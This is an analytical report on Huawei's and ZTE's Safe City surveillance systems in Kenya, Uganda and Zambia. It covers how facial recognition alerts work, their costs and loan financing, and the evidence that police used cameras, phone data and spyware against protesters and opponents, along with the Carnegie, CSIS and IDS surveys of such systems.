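# Huawei's Safe City surveillance systems in Africa and the debate over digital authoritarianism

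## What did Huawei sell, and how does a Safe City system work?

Huawei is a Chinese telecommunications company that Ren Zhengfei, a former army officer, founded in 1987. In Africa it mainly builds phone networks. Its components make up around 70 percent of the continent's 4G networks, according to the online magazine Coda Story. Since about 2014 it has also sold African governments a public-security package called Safe City, which joins street cameras, a data network, analysis software and a police command center where officers watch the feeds and send out patrols. Huawei markets it to police forces as a way to "predict, prevent, and reduce crime", according to company material quoted in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019). Other vendors use the same label, including the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, and at least one African system that press reports credit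 to Huawei is ZTE's work.

Critics see these sales as exports of digital authoritarianism, meaning a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor or punish its political opponents and keep power. Feldstein, who compiled a worldwide index of AI surveillance for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, calls the tools "value neutral" and warns that their presence does not mean a government is using them against democracy. Three questions are therefore separate: whether a government has installed a system, which may not work even if it has been installed, whether its police have used the system against opponents, and whether the government became more repressive as a result.

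### From camera to patrol

Suppose a woman walks past a camera in central Nairobi. The camera records her and sends the picture over a wireless or fiber-optic link to the command center at police headquarters. Officers there watch the city live and dispatch responders in an emergency, according to the Africa-China Reporting Project. Servers store the footage for a time. These steps don't require AI, but an officer has to be watching the right screen or has to search the recordings after a crime.

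The system uses AI to analyze the picture. Facial recognition software finds the face in the frame and turns it into a list of numbers, called a template, designed so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. The software compares this template with those of people on a watchlist, such as wanted suspects, and computes a similarity score for each. If a score passes a threshold set by the operators, the system displays an alert with both pictures. Number-plate recognition is simpler. The software converts the plate into letters and digits and looks them up. It can also log the time and place of every plate it reads, whether or not the car is on a list, so that police can reconstruct a journey weeks later.

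The software's alert is only a possible identification, and people do the rest of the work. An operator compares the pictures and decides whether to act, a dispatcher needs a patrol close by, and the patrol has to stop the right woman.

A facial recognition system can identify only people whose photographs it can search. A watchlist covers only the people police have already put on it. Identifying a stranger requires photographs of the whole population, which in practice means a national identity register. Heidi Swart, an independent researcher, told ADF (2026), a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, that linking cameras to a population register allows police to follow individuals, and that the stored data can be used to map a person's movements. A city with 500 cameras linked to a register may therefore have more power over its residents than one with 5,000 unlinked cameras.

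### Why most alerts can be false

Rare targets create a problem that better cameras do not remove. Take an illustrative case. Cameras scan 1,000,000 faces, 10 of them belong to people on the watchlist, and the software wrongly matches 0.1 percent of everyone else. Even if it catches all 10 targets, it also flags

0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

people who are on no list. The operators receive about 1,010 alerts, of which 10 are right, or roughly 1 percent. Software that is correct about 99.9 percent of innocent passers-by is thus wrong in 99 alerts out of 100. For half the alerts to be right, the false-match rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001 percent. Operators can move toward that by raising the threshold, but they then miss more of the real targets.

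The length of the watchlist also affects the risk of a false match. The 0.1 percent above is the chance of an error per passer-by. If it were instead the chance of an error per comparison, the probability of at least one false match when checking a passer-by against 1,000 names would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. An accuracy figure in a sales brochure therefore means little without the size of the watchlist and the match threshold.

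Police trials have shown this effect. Feldstein cites an independent 2019 report which found that 81 percent of the alerts from the London Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system were wrong. Software has improved since then, but even a system that rarely misidentifies a face can produce that error rate, because it is a share of alerts and not of all faces scanned.

Roberts (2023), a research fellow at the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) in Britain, writes in *Safety and regulating risks* that false matches disproportionately affect people with black or brown skin, and blames biased data. The article gives no measured error rates for Huawei's software or anyone else's, so it doesn't show how large any gap is in the systems that African police bought. If the false-match rate for dark-skinned faces were 0.5 percent instead of 0.1, the illustrative million scans would produce about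 5,000 false alerts instead of 1,000. Because nearly everyone on the street in Kampala or Lusaka is Black, the main effect there would be to overwhelm operators with false alerts, rather than to shift errors from one group to another.

### Kenya

Nairobi's system came after al-Shabab militants attacked the Westgate shopping complex in September 2013, an attack in which 67 people died. The government gave the contract to Safaricom, Kenya's leading mobile operator, with Huawei as its technology partner. Parliament at first stopped the signing because members doubted Safaricom's technical capacity, but a committee later approved the deal at about 15 billion shillings, as Business Daily's *House team clears Safaricom security tender award* reported.

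AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese development finance, puts the expected cost at 14.9 billion shillings, or $169.6 million. It lists cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa, a command center, a private 4G network for the police with 80 base stations, 7,600 handheld radios that could take photographs and video, fast internet for 195 police stations, and links to 600 police vehicles. The old radio system had carried only voice and text messages, according to Huawei's customer case study *Safaricom*. Much of the purchase was therefore a communications upgrade that any police force might want.

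Huawei reports 1,800 high-definition cameras, 200 traffic surveillance systems and a command center that supports 195 stations and more than 9,000 officers. Feldstein presents the project as an example of Huawei's facial recognition business, but the Huawei passage he quotes mentions high-definition video and command software, not face matching. The passage also claims that policing improved. CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* judged similar claims by the company impossible to verify.

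Interior minister Kipchumba Murkomen told the Senate in November 2025 that the system comprised 1,899 surveillance cameras and 281 number-plate cameras at 664 sites. He also said that its hardware and software had reached the end of their life and could no longer run reliably, which is hard to square with the headline of the report on his testimony, *Nairobi and Mombasa street cameras in good condition, Murkomen says* (Nyarangi, 2025). Detectives investigating a lawyer's murder had found that most police cameras in the center and along the victim's route were not working, so they relied on footage from a hotel, an office block and a school.

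Gitonga (2026), in *Key CCTV cameras were offline when Rex Masai was killed*, reports testimony from an inquest into Masai's shooting during the June 2024 protests. Andrews Kipchumba Limo, a police technician who helped run the command center, testified that only about 20 percent of the cameras in central Nairobi were working when Masai was shot. The figure had been about 80 percent before construction of the Nairobi Expressway, which cut the fiber cables along Uhuru Highway. The maintenance contract had ended in 2019, and no technicians were available for repairs. The expressway is finished, but the network has not returned to full operation.

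Kenya's plan to match faces against the national register had not been carried out by mid-2026. Murkomen said in June that a six-city system costing 22 to 25 billion shillings was in the last stages of procurement and would be in place within three to six months, according to Capital FM's *Govt Plans Sh25bn Facial Recognition System to Track Protest "Goons"* (2026). Kamau's *Nairobi to Get Facial Recognition Cameras First in Kenya's KSh25 Billion Security Push* (2026) reported that the system would link cameras to the National Registration Bureau's files, starting in Nairobi. The announcement is good evidence that Kenyan police did not already have a working link, twelve years after the first cameras went up, but it does not rule out smaller trials against a short watchlist.

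### Uganda

Uganda is the clearest case of Huawei selling a system with facial recognition. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Feldstein summarizes, Huawei employees encouraged Ugandan security officials to visit Algiers and study the company's video surveillance there. Uganda then agreed to buy a similar system, which cost $126 million according to *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.

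Installation moved quickly, and police said in 2019 that the work around Kampala was about 85 percent complete. Their spokesman, Fred Enanga, said the cameras were already changing policing, "with facial recognition and artificial intelligence" (The Irish Times, *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*). Techpoint Africa, a technology news site, counted about 2,500 of a planned 3,200 cameras in the capital, with other towns to follow.

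The contract is secret, and it is unclear whether the purchase followed procurement law, according to *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* by the campaign group Privacy International. The group also reports that police planned to connect the system to the revenue office, the immigration office and the national identification authority. A connection to the identification authority would give police the population register that Swart described, but Kenya's experience suggests that such a plan is weak evidence of a working connection.

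There is less evidence for 2025 and 2026 on Uganda than on Kenya. In June 2025 the rights group Unwanted Witness argued that smart-city projects in Uganda and neighboring countries function as mass surveillance systems, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. That argument concerns the cameras' purpose, not how many work. Enanga's statement remains the best direct evidence that police switched face matching on. There has been no public testimony like Limo's about Kampala's cameras, so it is unclear whether they are in good order or have decayed like Nairobi's.

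### Zambia

Accounts of surveillance in Lusaka mention the Chinese companies Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision, a surveillance equipment maker. The Irish Times listed Zambia among buyers of Huawei cameras. *China's Digital Silk Road Is Looking More Like an Iron Curtain* (Prasso, 2019) described a national data center that Huawei had built and a billboard for Hikvision cameras near ZTE's office.

ZTE held Zambia's Safe City contract itself. AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project* traces its history. The home affairs ministry signed a $210 million contract with ZTE in January 2013. That September the minister, Edgar Lungu, cancelled it after a public outcry and allegations of kickbacks. The government revived the project in 2015, and in October 2016 the China Development Bank, a state bank, agreed to lend $178.5 million for it. Citibank's British branch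 lent another $78.6 million in 2017. The loans total $257 million, which is more than the contract price but close to the total cost of about $250 million given in the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI use in Zambia's criminal justice system* (2026).

The news site Lusaka Times named ZTE as the builder of the Lusaka system in its report on the opening of the command center. Weber's *How China Built its Technosphere in Zambia* also names ZTE, dates the system's completion to 2022, and lists two other firms: China Jiangsu International, which worked with ZTE on the construction, and Sefonsoft, which supplied equipment for the command center. These accounts don't establish who made the street cameras, since a main contractor can buy parts from other makers, but it is a mistake to call the system Huawei's. The separate reports that Huawei staff helped Zambian officials spy on opponents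 concern intercepted messages and phone locations, not street cameras.

Zambia's system covers more of the country by radio than by camera. It has 11 regional command centers, 36 communication towers and police radio in 116 districts, but when it opened only four districts had street cameras: Lusaka, Ndola, Kitwe and Livingstone. The Oxford institute described it as in operation in July 2026 and as "reportedly" including facial and number-plate recognition, based on a comparison with Huawei and ZTE packages elsewhere. That comparison suggests what Zambia probably bought, but it is weak evidence that the police have turned those features on. Regulation has lagged behind the equipment, and a bill to regulate CCTV and define the command center's functions was only at its first reading in 2025, according to ZambiaLII's *The Closed-Circuit Television Public Protection Bill No. 1 of 2025* (2025).

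### Loans, prices and dependence

Other African countries made similar deals. Mauritius took long-term Chinese government financing that required it to hire Chinese firms, then hired Huawei for its Safe City, Feldstein writes. Ghana signed with Huawei and another Chinese company in 2012 for 800 cameras at $176 million, then in 2018 for 8,400 more, with $200 million from the Export-Import Bank of China and $35.5 million from Barclays Bank of Ghana, according to Roberts. The first phase works out at $220,000 per camera and the second at about $28,000, so much of the first bill must have gone on things other than cameras. Nigeria hired ZTE in 2010 for a $470 million network that had produced almost nothing six years later, Fortune (2016) reported.

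Governments commonly finance these systems with tied loans, which require them to buy from the lender country's companies. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, soft loans of this kind (loans with below-market interest rates) from Chinese banks paid for much of the surveillance spending in the eleven African countries that IDS studied. The loans were for equipment from Hikvision, Huawei and ZTE.

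The interest rate on the loan matters more than the price of the cameras, as a hypothetical example shows. If a government borrows $100 million and repays it in equal yearly installments over 20 years, it pays about $9.4 million a year at 7 percent interest and about $6.1 million at 2 percent. A vendor whose home bank lends at 2 percent could raise its price to $150 million, and the yearly payment would still be only about $9.2 million. To a finance minister looking at next year's budget, either price would look like a bargain next to a $100 million rival financed at 7 percent.

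A low purchase price does not always make a package cheap overall. In Zambia, a network of anti-corruption parliamentarians complained that ZTE had won the contract without a tender and that other bidders had offered lower prices. The terms of the Chinese loan there are unknown, and AidData could not establish whether a $100 million Chinese grant helped to pay for Nairobi's system. Vendors sometimes give systems away, as Huawei did in 2017 with a showcase system for the French town of Valenciennes. A vendor can recover the cost of a free or cheap first installation if the customer returns for maintenance, upgrades and more cameras.

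Customers tend to return because changing supplier is expensive. Cameras, storage and analysis software have to work together, and a new vendor may be unable to use what the old one left. One company's software generally cannot read another's face templates, so police who switch have to rebuild the watchlist from the original photographs, as well as retrain operators. Feldstein notes that Huawei also offers continuing help to set up, operate and manage its systems. The debt can outlast the equipment. Murkomen described Nairobi's hardware as worn out after eight years, while a long-term loan may run for twenty.

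Kenya's plans give a rough idea of what it costs to replace a system. The one it was buying in 2026 would cost around one and a half times the original contract in shillings, though it would also cover more cities and add face matching. The company that can shut a system down is not always the foreign manufacturer. Safaricom, a Kenyan company, once threatened to disconnect the police system over unpaid bills, and the Treasury released 1.5 billion shillings to keep it running, according to a Kenyan press report that Money in Africa republished.

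## Were the systems used against opponents and protesters?

The best-known allegation against Huawei in Africa comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation by Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019), which reported that Huawei technicians had personally helped security officers in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. The allegation concerns phones, but some later accounts wrongly treat the investigation as evidence about Safe City cameras.

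### The Wall Street Journal investigation

In Uganda the target was Robert Kyagulanyi, a singer and member of parliament better known as Bobi Wine, whose concerts had become rallies against President Yoweri Museveni. Security officials told the Journal that in December 2018 a six-man police unit in Kampala received an order to read his encrypted messages. The officers tried for days with spyware, software that secretly reads a phone's contents, but failed, so they asked for help from Huawei technicians who worked in their offices. The technicians used another company's spyware and got into a group chat within two days. In the chat the officers found the names of 11 lawmakers whom Wine planned to bring on stage at a concert. Police surrounded the venue and arrested Wine and dozens of his supporters.

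In Zambia the targets were bloggers who ran Koswe ("The Rat"), a news site critical of President Edgar Lungu. Two officials in the telecom regulator's cybercrime unit said that Huawei employees got into the bloggers' Facebook pages, located their phones, and stayed in contact with the police who went to arrest them near Solwezi in April 2019.

The reporters interviewed more than a dozen senior security officials who worked with Huawei in African countries, most of them anonymous. They also saw internal police documents that named the Huawei engineers in Uganda, and screenshots of Wine's group chat. The screenshots are good evidence that police had read the messages, but not of who had opened them. The article does not specify what the documents recorded the engineers doing, so the evidence for Huawei's part in the break-in is mainly the officials' word. Their accounts are more credible because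 they were describing their own units' work, but outsiders cannot question them.

Some of the Zambian evidence is public. The ruling Patriotic Front had written on its Facebook page that police and "Chinese experts at Huawei have managed to track" the bloggers and arrest them. The party's spokesman, Antonio Mwanza, then told the Journal that the regulator worked with Huawei to stop people spreading "fake news". The party had no obvious reason to invent Huawei's involvement, though it might have exaggerated its technical abilities to frighten critics.

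The reporters found no evidence of spying by or for Beijing. They also did not find that Huawei's executives in China knew of or approved the operations, or that anything particular to Huawei's network technology made the interception possible.

Huawei and both governments denied the story. Huawei told the Journal that an internal investigation had cleared its employees and that it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" for such work. Its lawyers then sent the newspaper a letter, reprinted in ITWeb's *Huawei sends Wall Street Journal letter of legal demand* (2019), that called the anonymous sources false and misleading and accused the Journal of reckless disregard for the truth. SecurityWeek's *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents* quotes Museveni's spokesman, Don Wanyama, calling the claim "totally false" and Zambia's government spokeswoman, Dora Siliya,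 calling it "malicious". Siliya's denial is hard to reconcile with the ruling party's own Facebook post. Before publication, another Ugandan spokesman had confirmed that Huawei technicians worked with the police and intelligence agencies, but would not discuss interception.

Huawei also said that it had never sold a Safe City system in Zambia, which fits the record of ZTE's contract there. But DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019) listed Zambia among Huawei's Safe City customers, and The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* suggested that the technicians had located the bloggers "apparently using" Huawei's Safe City systems. The Journal's account of the arrests involves phones, Facebook pages and spyware, so both operations could have gone ahead without street cameras in either country.

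### Uganda: footage after the November 2020 protests

Ugandan opposition politicians expected police to use the cameras against them. Ingrid Turinawe of the Forum for Democratic Change, then the largest opposition party, said the cameras' only purpose was to "hunt us and persecute us", according to BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). Police replied that they needed the footage because they had too few detectives and relied on slow, unreliable witness interviews. Critics doubted that an underpaid force would use the footage well. One advocacy group had given police its own recording of a 2016 robbery in which a guard died, and months later officers said they had lost the file.

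The system faced its first big political test on November 18, 2020, when police arrested Wine, by then a presidential candidate, and two days of protests and riots followed. More than 50 people died. By the next day, security agencies were searching camera recordings for suspects, according to Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020). They were looking for groups that had burned tires in the road, looted shops, or stripped women wearing yellow, the ruling party's color.

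Ugandan police later confirmed to reporters that Huawei's cameras had helped them find "some of" the more than 836 people they had arrested, according to *Uganda is using Huawei's facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), a Quartz Africa report preserved in the AI Incident Database. Two other reports claimed more than the police had confirmed. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses* cited Quartz but implied that the cameras had tracked down all 836. *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020), from the Ugandan newspaper The Observer, attributed more than 1,000 arrests to Huawei's facial recognition and gave no source for the figure.

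It is less clear whether facial recognition software identified anyone. An officer can replay a recording and spot a known face, or circulate a still picture, without the software. Police had said in 2019 that they already used facial recognition, so they may well have used it here, but Kampala Post mentioned only officers "scrutinizing the videos". It also reported that people already in custody were helping to identify others, so some arrests probably began with an informant.

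Ugandan police used Safe City cameras to find people after protests over the arrest of the president's main challenger. None of the reports breaks the arrests down by charge, so it is unclear how many of those people had done nothing except protest. Police in a democracy would also use recordings to find people who looted shops or assaulted women. But the Ugandan agencies were also looking for "ringleaders", and they worked under an anti-terrorism task force that was partly undercover. Neither Quartz nor The Observer mentions police using the same recordings to establish who killed the people who died.

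An unnamed Huawei official told The Observer that the company's job was to supply the technology and that its staff had no part in the crackdown. That may be true, since police can search recordings without Huawei's help.

There is less evidence for broader claims about Uganda. Quartz mentioned rights groups' reports that police had used the cameras to monitor opposition rallies since 2019, but it described no particular rally. Kisakye, a journalist at The Observer, reported that the rights group Unwanted Witness claimed in 2025 that the state follows people on CCTV and then hacks their phones with spyware. Kisakye's article gives the 2018 operation against Wine as its example, but the Journal's account of that operation described no use of cameras.

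Violence returned around Uganda's election of January 15, 2026. Before the vote, the authorities arrested government opponents, closed rights groups and cut off the internet, according to Shelton's DW report *Uganda* (2026). Soldiers and police likely killed at least 16 people between January 15 and 18, according to Amnesty International's *Uganda* (2026), which also described arbitrary arrests and torture of opposition supporters. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Uganda* (2026) reports that state surveillance expanded significantly during 2025. These reports do not link any arrest to a camera, and no police statement like the one from 2020 has come to light.

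Vehicle tracking may matter more in future. *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight* (Kimathi, 2026) reported that two senior officials praised the police camera network before parliament's infrastructure committee in October 2026. The committee was examining a separate $257 million contract for traceable digital number plates. The next day, *Uganda is tracking its vehicles* (Kisakye, 2026) argued that no law specifies who may look at vehicle data. If that is right, an officer could look up an opposition organizer's car without a court having to review the search.

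### Kenya: cameras or phones?

Kenya's protests began in June 2024 over a bill to raise taxes and resumed in 2025 over police brutality. Amnesty International's *This fear, everyone is feeling it* (2025) estimates that excessive force by security agencies led to at least 3,000 arbitrary arrests, 83 enforced disappearances and 128 killings from June 2024 on. Activists told Amnesty that covert police units had used technology to track their targets. The activists mostly blamed phone-location data from the mobile operator Safaricom. Safaricom also built Nairobi's camera network, so accusations about its phone data can easily be mistaken for accusations about the cameras.

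The evidence of phone tracing is fairly strong in one case. In November 2024, police traced David Mokaya, a university student, over a social media post about President William Ruto. At his trial in September 2025, a police officer stationed at Safaricom admitted that police had traced Mokaya without a court order, and said he had not known that the law required one. A year earlier, the Nation, a Kenyan newspaper, had reported that security agencies had had "virtually unfettered access" to Safaricom's call and location records for years.

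Safaricom replied that it shares customer data only by lawful means and that its systems cannot track a subscriber's live location. Its lawyers called the Nation's articles inaccurate, declined to discuss the trial, and did not say whether the company had investigated. Police could also find someone with recent location records, so the denial about live tracking does not refute the officer's testimony.

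The evidence is thinner for the people who disappeared. Bernard Kavuli stated in an affidavit that he had received suspicious calls shortly before his captors seized him and held him for more than two weeks. Amnesty thought the callers might have been trying to locate his phone. Other activists noticed redirected calls or network faults. These observations are consistent with phone tracking, but poor service can also cause faults. Amnesty described tracking with Safaricom's help as something activists "widely believe", and discussed its effects "whether or not" further evidence supports the allegations.

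Amnesty mentions the cameras only as background. It describes central Nairobi as "densely monitored through facial recognition cameras", but does not report that police used them to find any of the missing people. In its reply to Amnesty, Safaricom described CCTV with live footage for a command center and did not mention face matching. The state of the network also casts doubt on Amnesty's description. It was mostly out of order in the city center during the June 2024 protests and apparently had no working link to the national register.

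Facial recognition helps police identify strangers in a crowd, but many of the people who disappeared were prominent on social media, so their captors already knew their names and needed to know where they were. Tracking a phone is a far better way to find someone than using street cameras, and it also works outside the city center. Police noticed Albert Ojwang, a blogger who died in police custody in June 2025, because of an online post. They arrested him in Homa Bay, 350 kilometers from Nairobi and outside the two cities that the camera network covered.

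Police also had other methods. Activists told Amnesty that officers had forced them to unlock their phones. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found that someone had put spyware on two filmmakers' phones while the men were in police custody. Police may also have relied on informants, whom the activists and Amnesty's researchers could not easily have detected. Officers could also have used footage from a working camera to identify someone at a march, but Amnesty documents no such case.

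### Zambia: no documented camera case

No public report ties Zambia's street cameras to the surveillance of a particular opponent or protester, either before or after Hakainde Hichilema defeated Lungu in the August 2021 election. Lungu's government ordered the network but left it unfinished, and Hichilema's government, which came to power after the blogger arrests, completed it. A year after the change of government, the network was exempted from a halt on digital projects because it was 98 percent complete, according to ITWeb's *Zambia presses ahead with controversial US$210m CCTV camera project* (2022).

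That government has since cracked down on its own opponents. Human Rights Watch's *Zambia* (2026) describes police and soldiers forcibly disappearing, detaining and beating opposition members and critics around the election of August 2026. The day after the vote, security forces raided a property in Lusaka linked to Brian Mundubile, an opposition presidential candidate, according to Amnesty International. In December Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities had shut down a planned civil society protest. Police could have used Lusaka's street cameras, but they do not need cameras to raid a candidate's property or stop a protest that its organizers have announced.

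The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the cameras have not been misused. Zambians saw cameras go up without knowing what they were for, and the government held no public consultation, according to research by Sarah Chiumbu that the digital rights network APC cites. A protester in Lusaka might never learn that police had identified them on camera.

### Staying away for fear of the cameras

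Surveillance can suppress protest without any arrests if people stay at home because they expect police to identify them. Researchers call this a chilling effect. The effect depends more on what people believe than on what the equipment can do. A student in Nairobi may avoid a march because she thinks the cameras will recognize her, even if their cables were cut years ago. In Kampala, police encouraged this belief by announcing that they were searching the recordings.

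The best evidence of changed behavior comes from Kenya, and most of it concerns phones and social media. All 31 young activists in Amnesty's study said they had changed how they posted online in response to a hostile environment. Some protesters avoided Safaricom or switched to old keypad phones, hoping to be harder to trace. Semafor's *Kenya's Safaricom faces abductions backlash* (2025) reported that some government critics had publicly given up their Safaricom lines. Amnesty also found that parents had pleaded with their children not to protest or criticize the police.

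It is unclear how much of this fear the cameras caused. People who had seen others abducted and shot had stronger reasons to stay at home. Amnesty also interviewed people who had joined the 2024 protests, so its sample cannot show how many others stayed away. Thousands of young Kenyans protested again in June 2025. A better test would survey residents of similar neighborhoods with and without cameras, and ask separately about fear of identification and fear of violence. So far, there is good evidence that some Kenyans changed their behavior because they feared surveillance, but little evidence that Safe City cameras in particular reduced attendance at protests in any of the three countries.

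### Ranking the cases

The strongest evidence is courtroom testimony and public admissions by the people who did the tracking, because they had reason to keep quiet. Accounts from anonymous officials are weaker, especially if reporters saw no documents, and the suspicions of people who believe they were targets are weakest. The evidence is stronger in the Zambian blogger case than in Wine's because the ruling party's post was public, although the Journal had more detail and more documents on Uganda. Uganda in 2020 is the only case in which police said they had used Safe City cameras.

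| Rank | Case | Tool | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kenya, tracing of David Mokaya, 2024 | Phone data | Police officer's testimony in court | One case, with no link to Huawei |
| 2 | Uganda, arrests after the November 2020 protests | Safe City cameras | Police confirmation to reporters | Role of face matching, and how many of those arrested were peaceful |
| 3 | Zambia, opposition bloggers, 2019 | Phones and Facebook accounts | Ruling party's post, its spokesman and two unnamed officials | What exactly Huawei's staff did |
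| 4 | Uganda, Bobi Wine, 2018 | Spyware | Unnamed officials, police documents and screenshots | Little public evidence of Huawei's role |
| 5 | Kenya, abductions of activists, 2024–25 | Phone data | Activists' accounts and one affidavit | Proof of how the captors found them |
| 6 | Kenya, protesters, 2024–25 | Safe City cameras | Cameras in the area of the protests | No identified case, and most cameras in the center out of order in June 2024 |
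| 7 | Uganda and Zambia, 2026 elections | Safe City cameras | Cameras in place during a crackdown | No identified case |

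## What do the Carnegie, CSIS and IDS surveys count?

Police admissions and court testimony cover only a handful of cases, so they don't show how many governments own such systems or whether autocracies buy them more often than democracies do. Researchers have tried to find out by counting different things. Feldstein's index for Carnegie counts countries. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, counted agreements with Huawei, and IDS added up African governments' spending.

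### Which countries have AI surveillance?

Feldstein built the AI Global Surveillance Index (AIGS Index) in 2019 with one full-time researcher and some volunteers. For 176 countries, they went through news reports, company documents, academic articles and campaign groups' reports, mostly from 2017 to 2019, and sorted them into three tiers. The first tier was major international newspapers and magazines, and the second was national media. The third was blogs and other web pages, which counted only if several other sources backed them up. A country entered the index if it had a smart-city or safe-city platform for public security, facial recognition, or "smart policing", in which software analyzes crime records and other data to guide police work. Feldstein left out Angola and Tunisia, among others, because the evidence was only circumstantial.

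Each entry is a yes or a no, so a government with one modest system counts the same as China's, and lawful use counts the same as abuse. Feldstein did not score how heavily each government used the technology, because so little was known that the scores would have reflected the researchers' own biases.

By this test, at least 75 of the 176 countries used AI surveillance. Huawei supplied at least 50 of them. Japan's NEC, the largest non-Chinese supplier, supplied 14, and American firms together supplied 32.

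Fifteen of the 75 countries in the Carnegie index are in Africa: Algeria, Botswana, Egypt, Ghana, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Huawei is listed as a supplier in all of them except Namibia. Feldstein called sub-Saharan Africa a "laggard" because researchers had found AI surveillance in fewer than a quarter of its countries, and he thought technological underdevelopment was the most likely reason.

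A country's entry may show little about what its police can do. Kenya is counted as a user of facial recognition, though in 2026 its government was still buying a system to match faces against the national register. ZTE held the largest known contract in both Nigeria and Zambia, but Nigeria's entry lists only Huawei, and Zambia's lists ZTE alongside Huawei and Hikvision.

In *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, the video surveillance trade publication IPVM found that some of the index's sources described ordinary cameras with no AI, such as 2009 case studies of Axis cameras in China and South Korea. It also found that the index missed many real AI systems. South Africa's entry names only Huawei, although Hikvision was selling cameras with AI in virtually every country and had taken a sales tour to ten South African cities. IPVM also objected to ranking companies by the number of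 countries they appear in, because Huawei and IBM had documented their projects better than their rivals had. Huawei's lead therefore partly reflects how much it publicized its projects. Feldstein's paper had itself warned that Huawei might have a reason to advertise its abilities.

Feldstein replied that the index was meant to capture large-scale government use, such as 1,000 facial recognition cameras linked to an operations center in a capital, not a police department's purchase of a few cameras. He accepted that the Axis sources did not belong and removed a Canadian shopping-mall trial. He also relabeled smart-city sources unrelated to surveillance, which he said had never counted toward a country's entry.

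The number of users in the index later rose to 97 among 179 countries, according to *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022). Some of the increase may reflect new purchases, but the update also added social media surveillance as a category, covered "big data" systems as well as AI, and drew on about three more years of sources.

Other counts for Africa vary widely. Jili, in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, put the number of African governments using Huawei's surveillance technology at sixteen. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* listed only nine countries with smart-city surveillance from any Chinese company, and did not include Nigeria, Egypt or Algeria.

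### Do autocracies buy more of it?

Liberal democracies were the most likely to use AI surveillance in 2019, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*. Feldstein found it in 51 percent of liberal democracies, 41 percent of electoral democracies, 41 percent of electoral autocracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. He grouped countries by their average score on three ratings of democracy and freedom.

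The gap depends on only a few countries. The index contains 20 liberal democracies and 10 closed autocracies, and the percentages imply that these are out of totals of about 39 and 27. If the researchers missed four closed autocracies with such systems, the true share would be 14 of 27, or 52 percent, and the gap would disappear. They could easily have missed four, because the index relies on public sources and closed governments are better able to keep a purchase out of the press.

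Military spending predicted the use of AI surveillance better than regime type did. Forty of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets used it, compared with 35 of the other 126, or 28 percent. Feldstein noted that big military spenders also tend to have stronger economies and more technical capacity, so the budgets may not be the cause.

CSIS seemed to find the opposite about regimes. In 2019 Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin counted 73 Safe City agreements between Huawei and partners in 52 countries. Of these agreements, 71 percent were in countries with an average rating of "partly free" or "not free" for 2009 to 2018 from Freedom House, an American group that grades political rights and civil liberties.

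That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all countries have such ratings. In its 2019 edition, Freedom House rated 109 of 195 countries, or 56 percent, partly free or not free. If Huawei's agreements had been spread evenly across the world's countries, about 56 percent would have been in this group, but the actual share was 15 points higher. There were about 48 agreements for every 100 countries rated partly free or not free, and 25 for every 100 rated free. The comparison is rough because it uses one year's ratings alongside a ten-year average, but Huawei's agreements were more common in less free countries.

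This does not contradict Feldstein's result. His 51 percent is the share of liberal democracies that use AI surveillance from any supplier, while CSIS's 71 percent is the share of Huawei's agreements that are in less free countries. Both figures can be high because most countries are not liberal democracies. A count of the entries in Feldstein's index gives the same pattern, with group sizes worked out from the published percentages:

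| Group | Countries | Use AI surveillance | Huawei named as supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracies | 39 | 20 (51%) | 9 (23%) |
| All other countries | 137 | 55 (40%) | 40 (29%) |

The last column leaves out China, whose entry gives "multiple" suppliers. Of the 75 users, 55 (73 percent) were not liberal democracies. That share is almost the same as CSIS's figure, even though liberal democracies were more likely than other countries to be users. The two surveys also agree that Huawei was somewhat more common outside the liberal democracies.

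The similar findings of the Carnegie and CSIS surveys are weaker support than they seem, because CSIS used Carnegie's index as a source, along with Huawei's promotional material. Agreements are also an imprecise unit to count, since one might cover anything from a single commercial development to a whole country. The 73 agreements Hillman and McCalpin counted for CSIS include deals with private companies and memorandums of understanding, which often don't commit anyone to buy anything. About 16 of the 73 were in sub-Saharan Africa.

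Income may explain part of the pattern. Middle-income countries also accounted for 71 percent of the agreements, and Hillman and McCalpin found that income was about as strong a predictor as freedom. The counts cannot show whether a government in such a country chose Huawei because it wanted more control over its people or because the equipment was affordable.

### How much have African governments spent?

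IDS and the African Digital Rights Network, a group of about 50 activists, analysts and academics, published *Smart City Surveillance in Africa* in March 2026. Roberts edited it with Wairagala Wakabi, who runs the African digital policy group CIPESA, and the Open Society Foundation funded it, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. The researchers studied public cameras with facial or number-plate recognition in 11 countries and found that governments had spent at least $2 billion.

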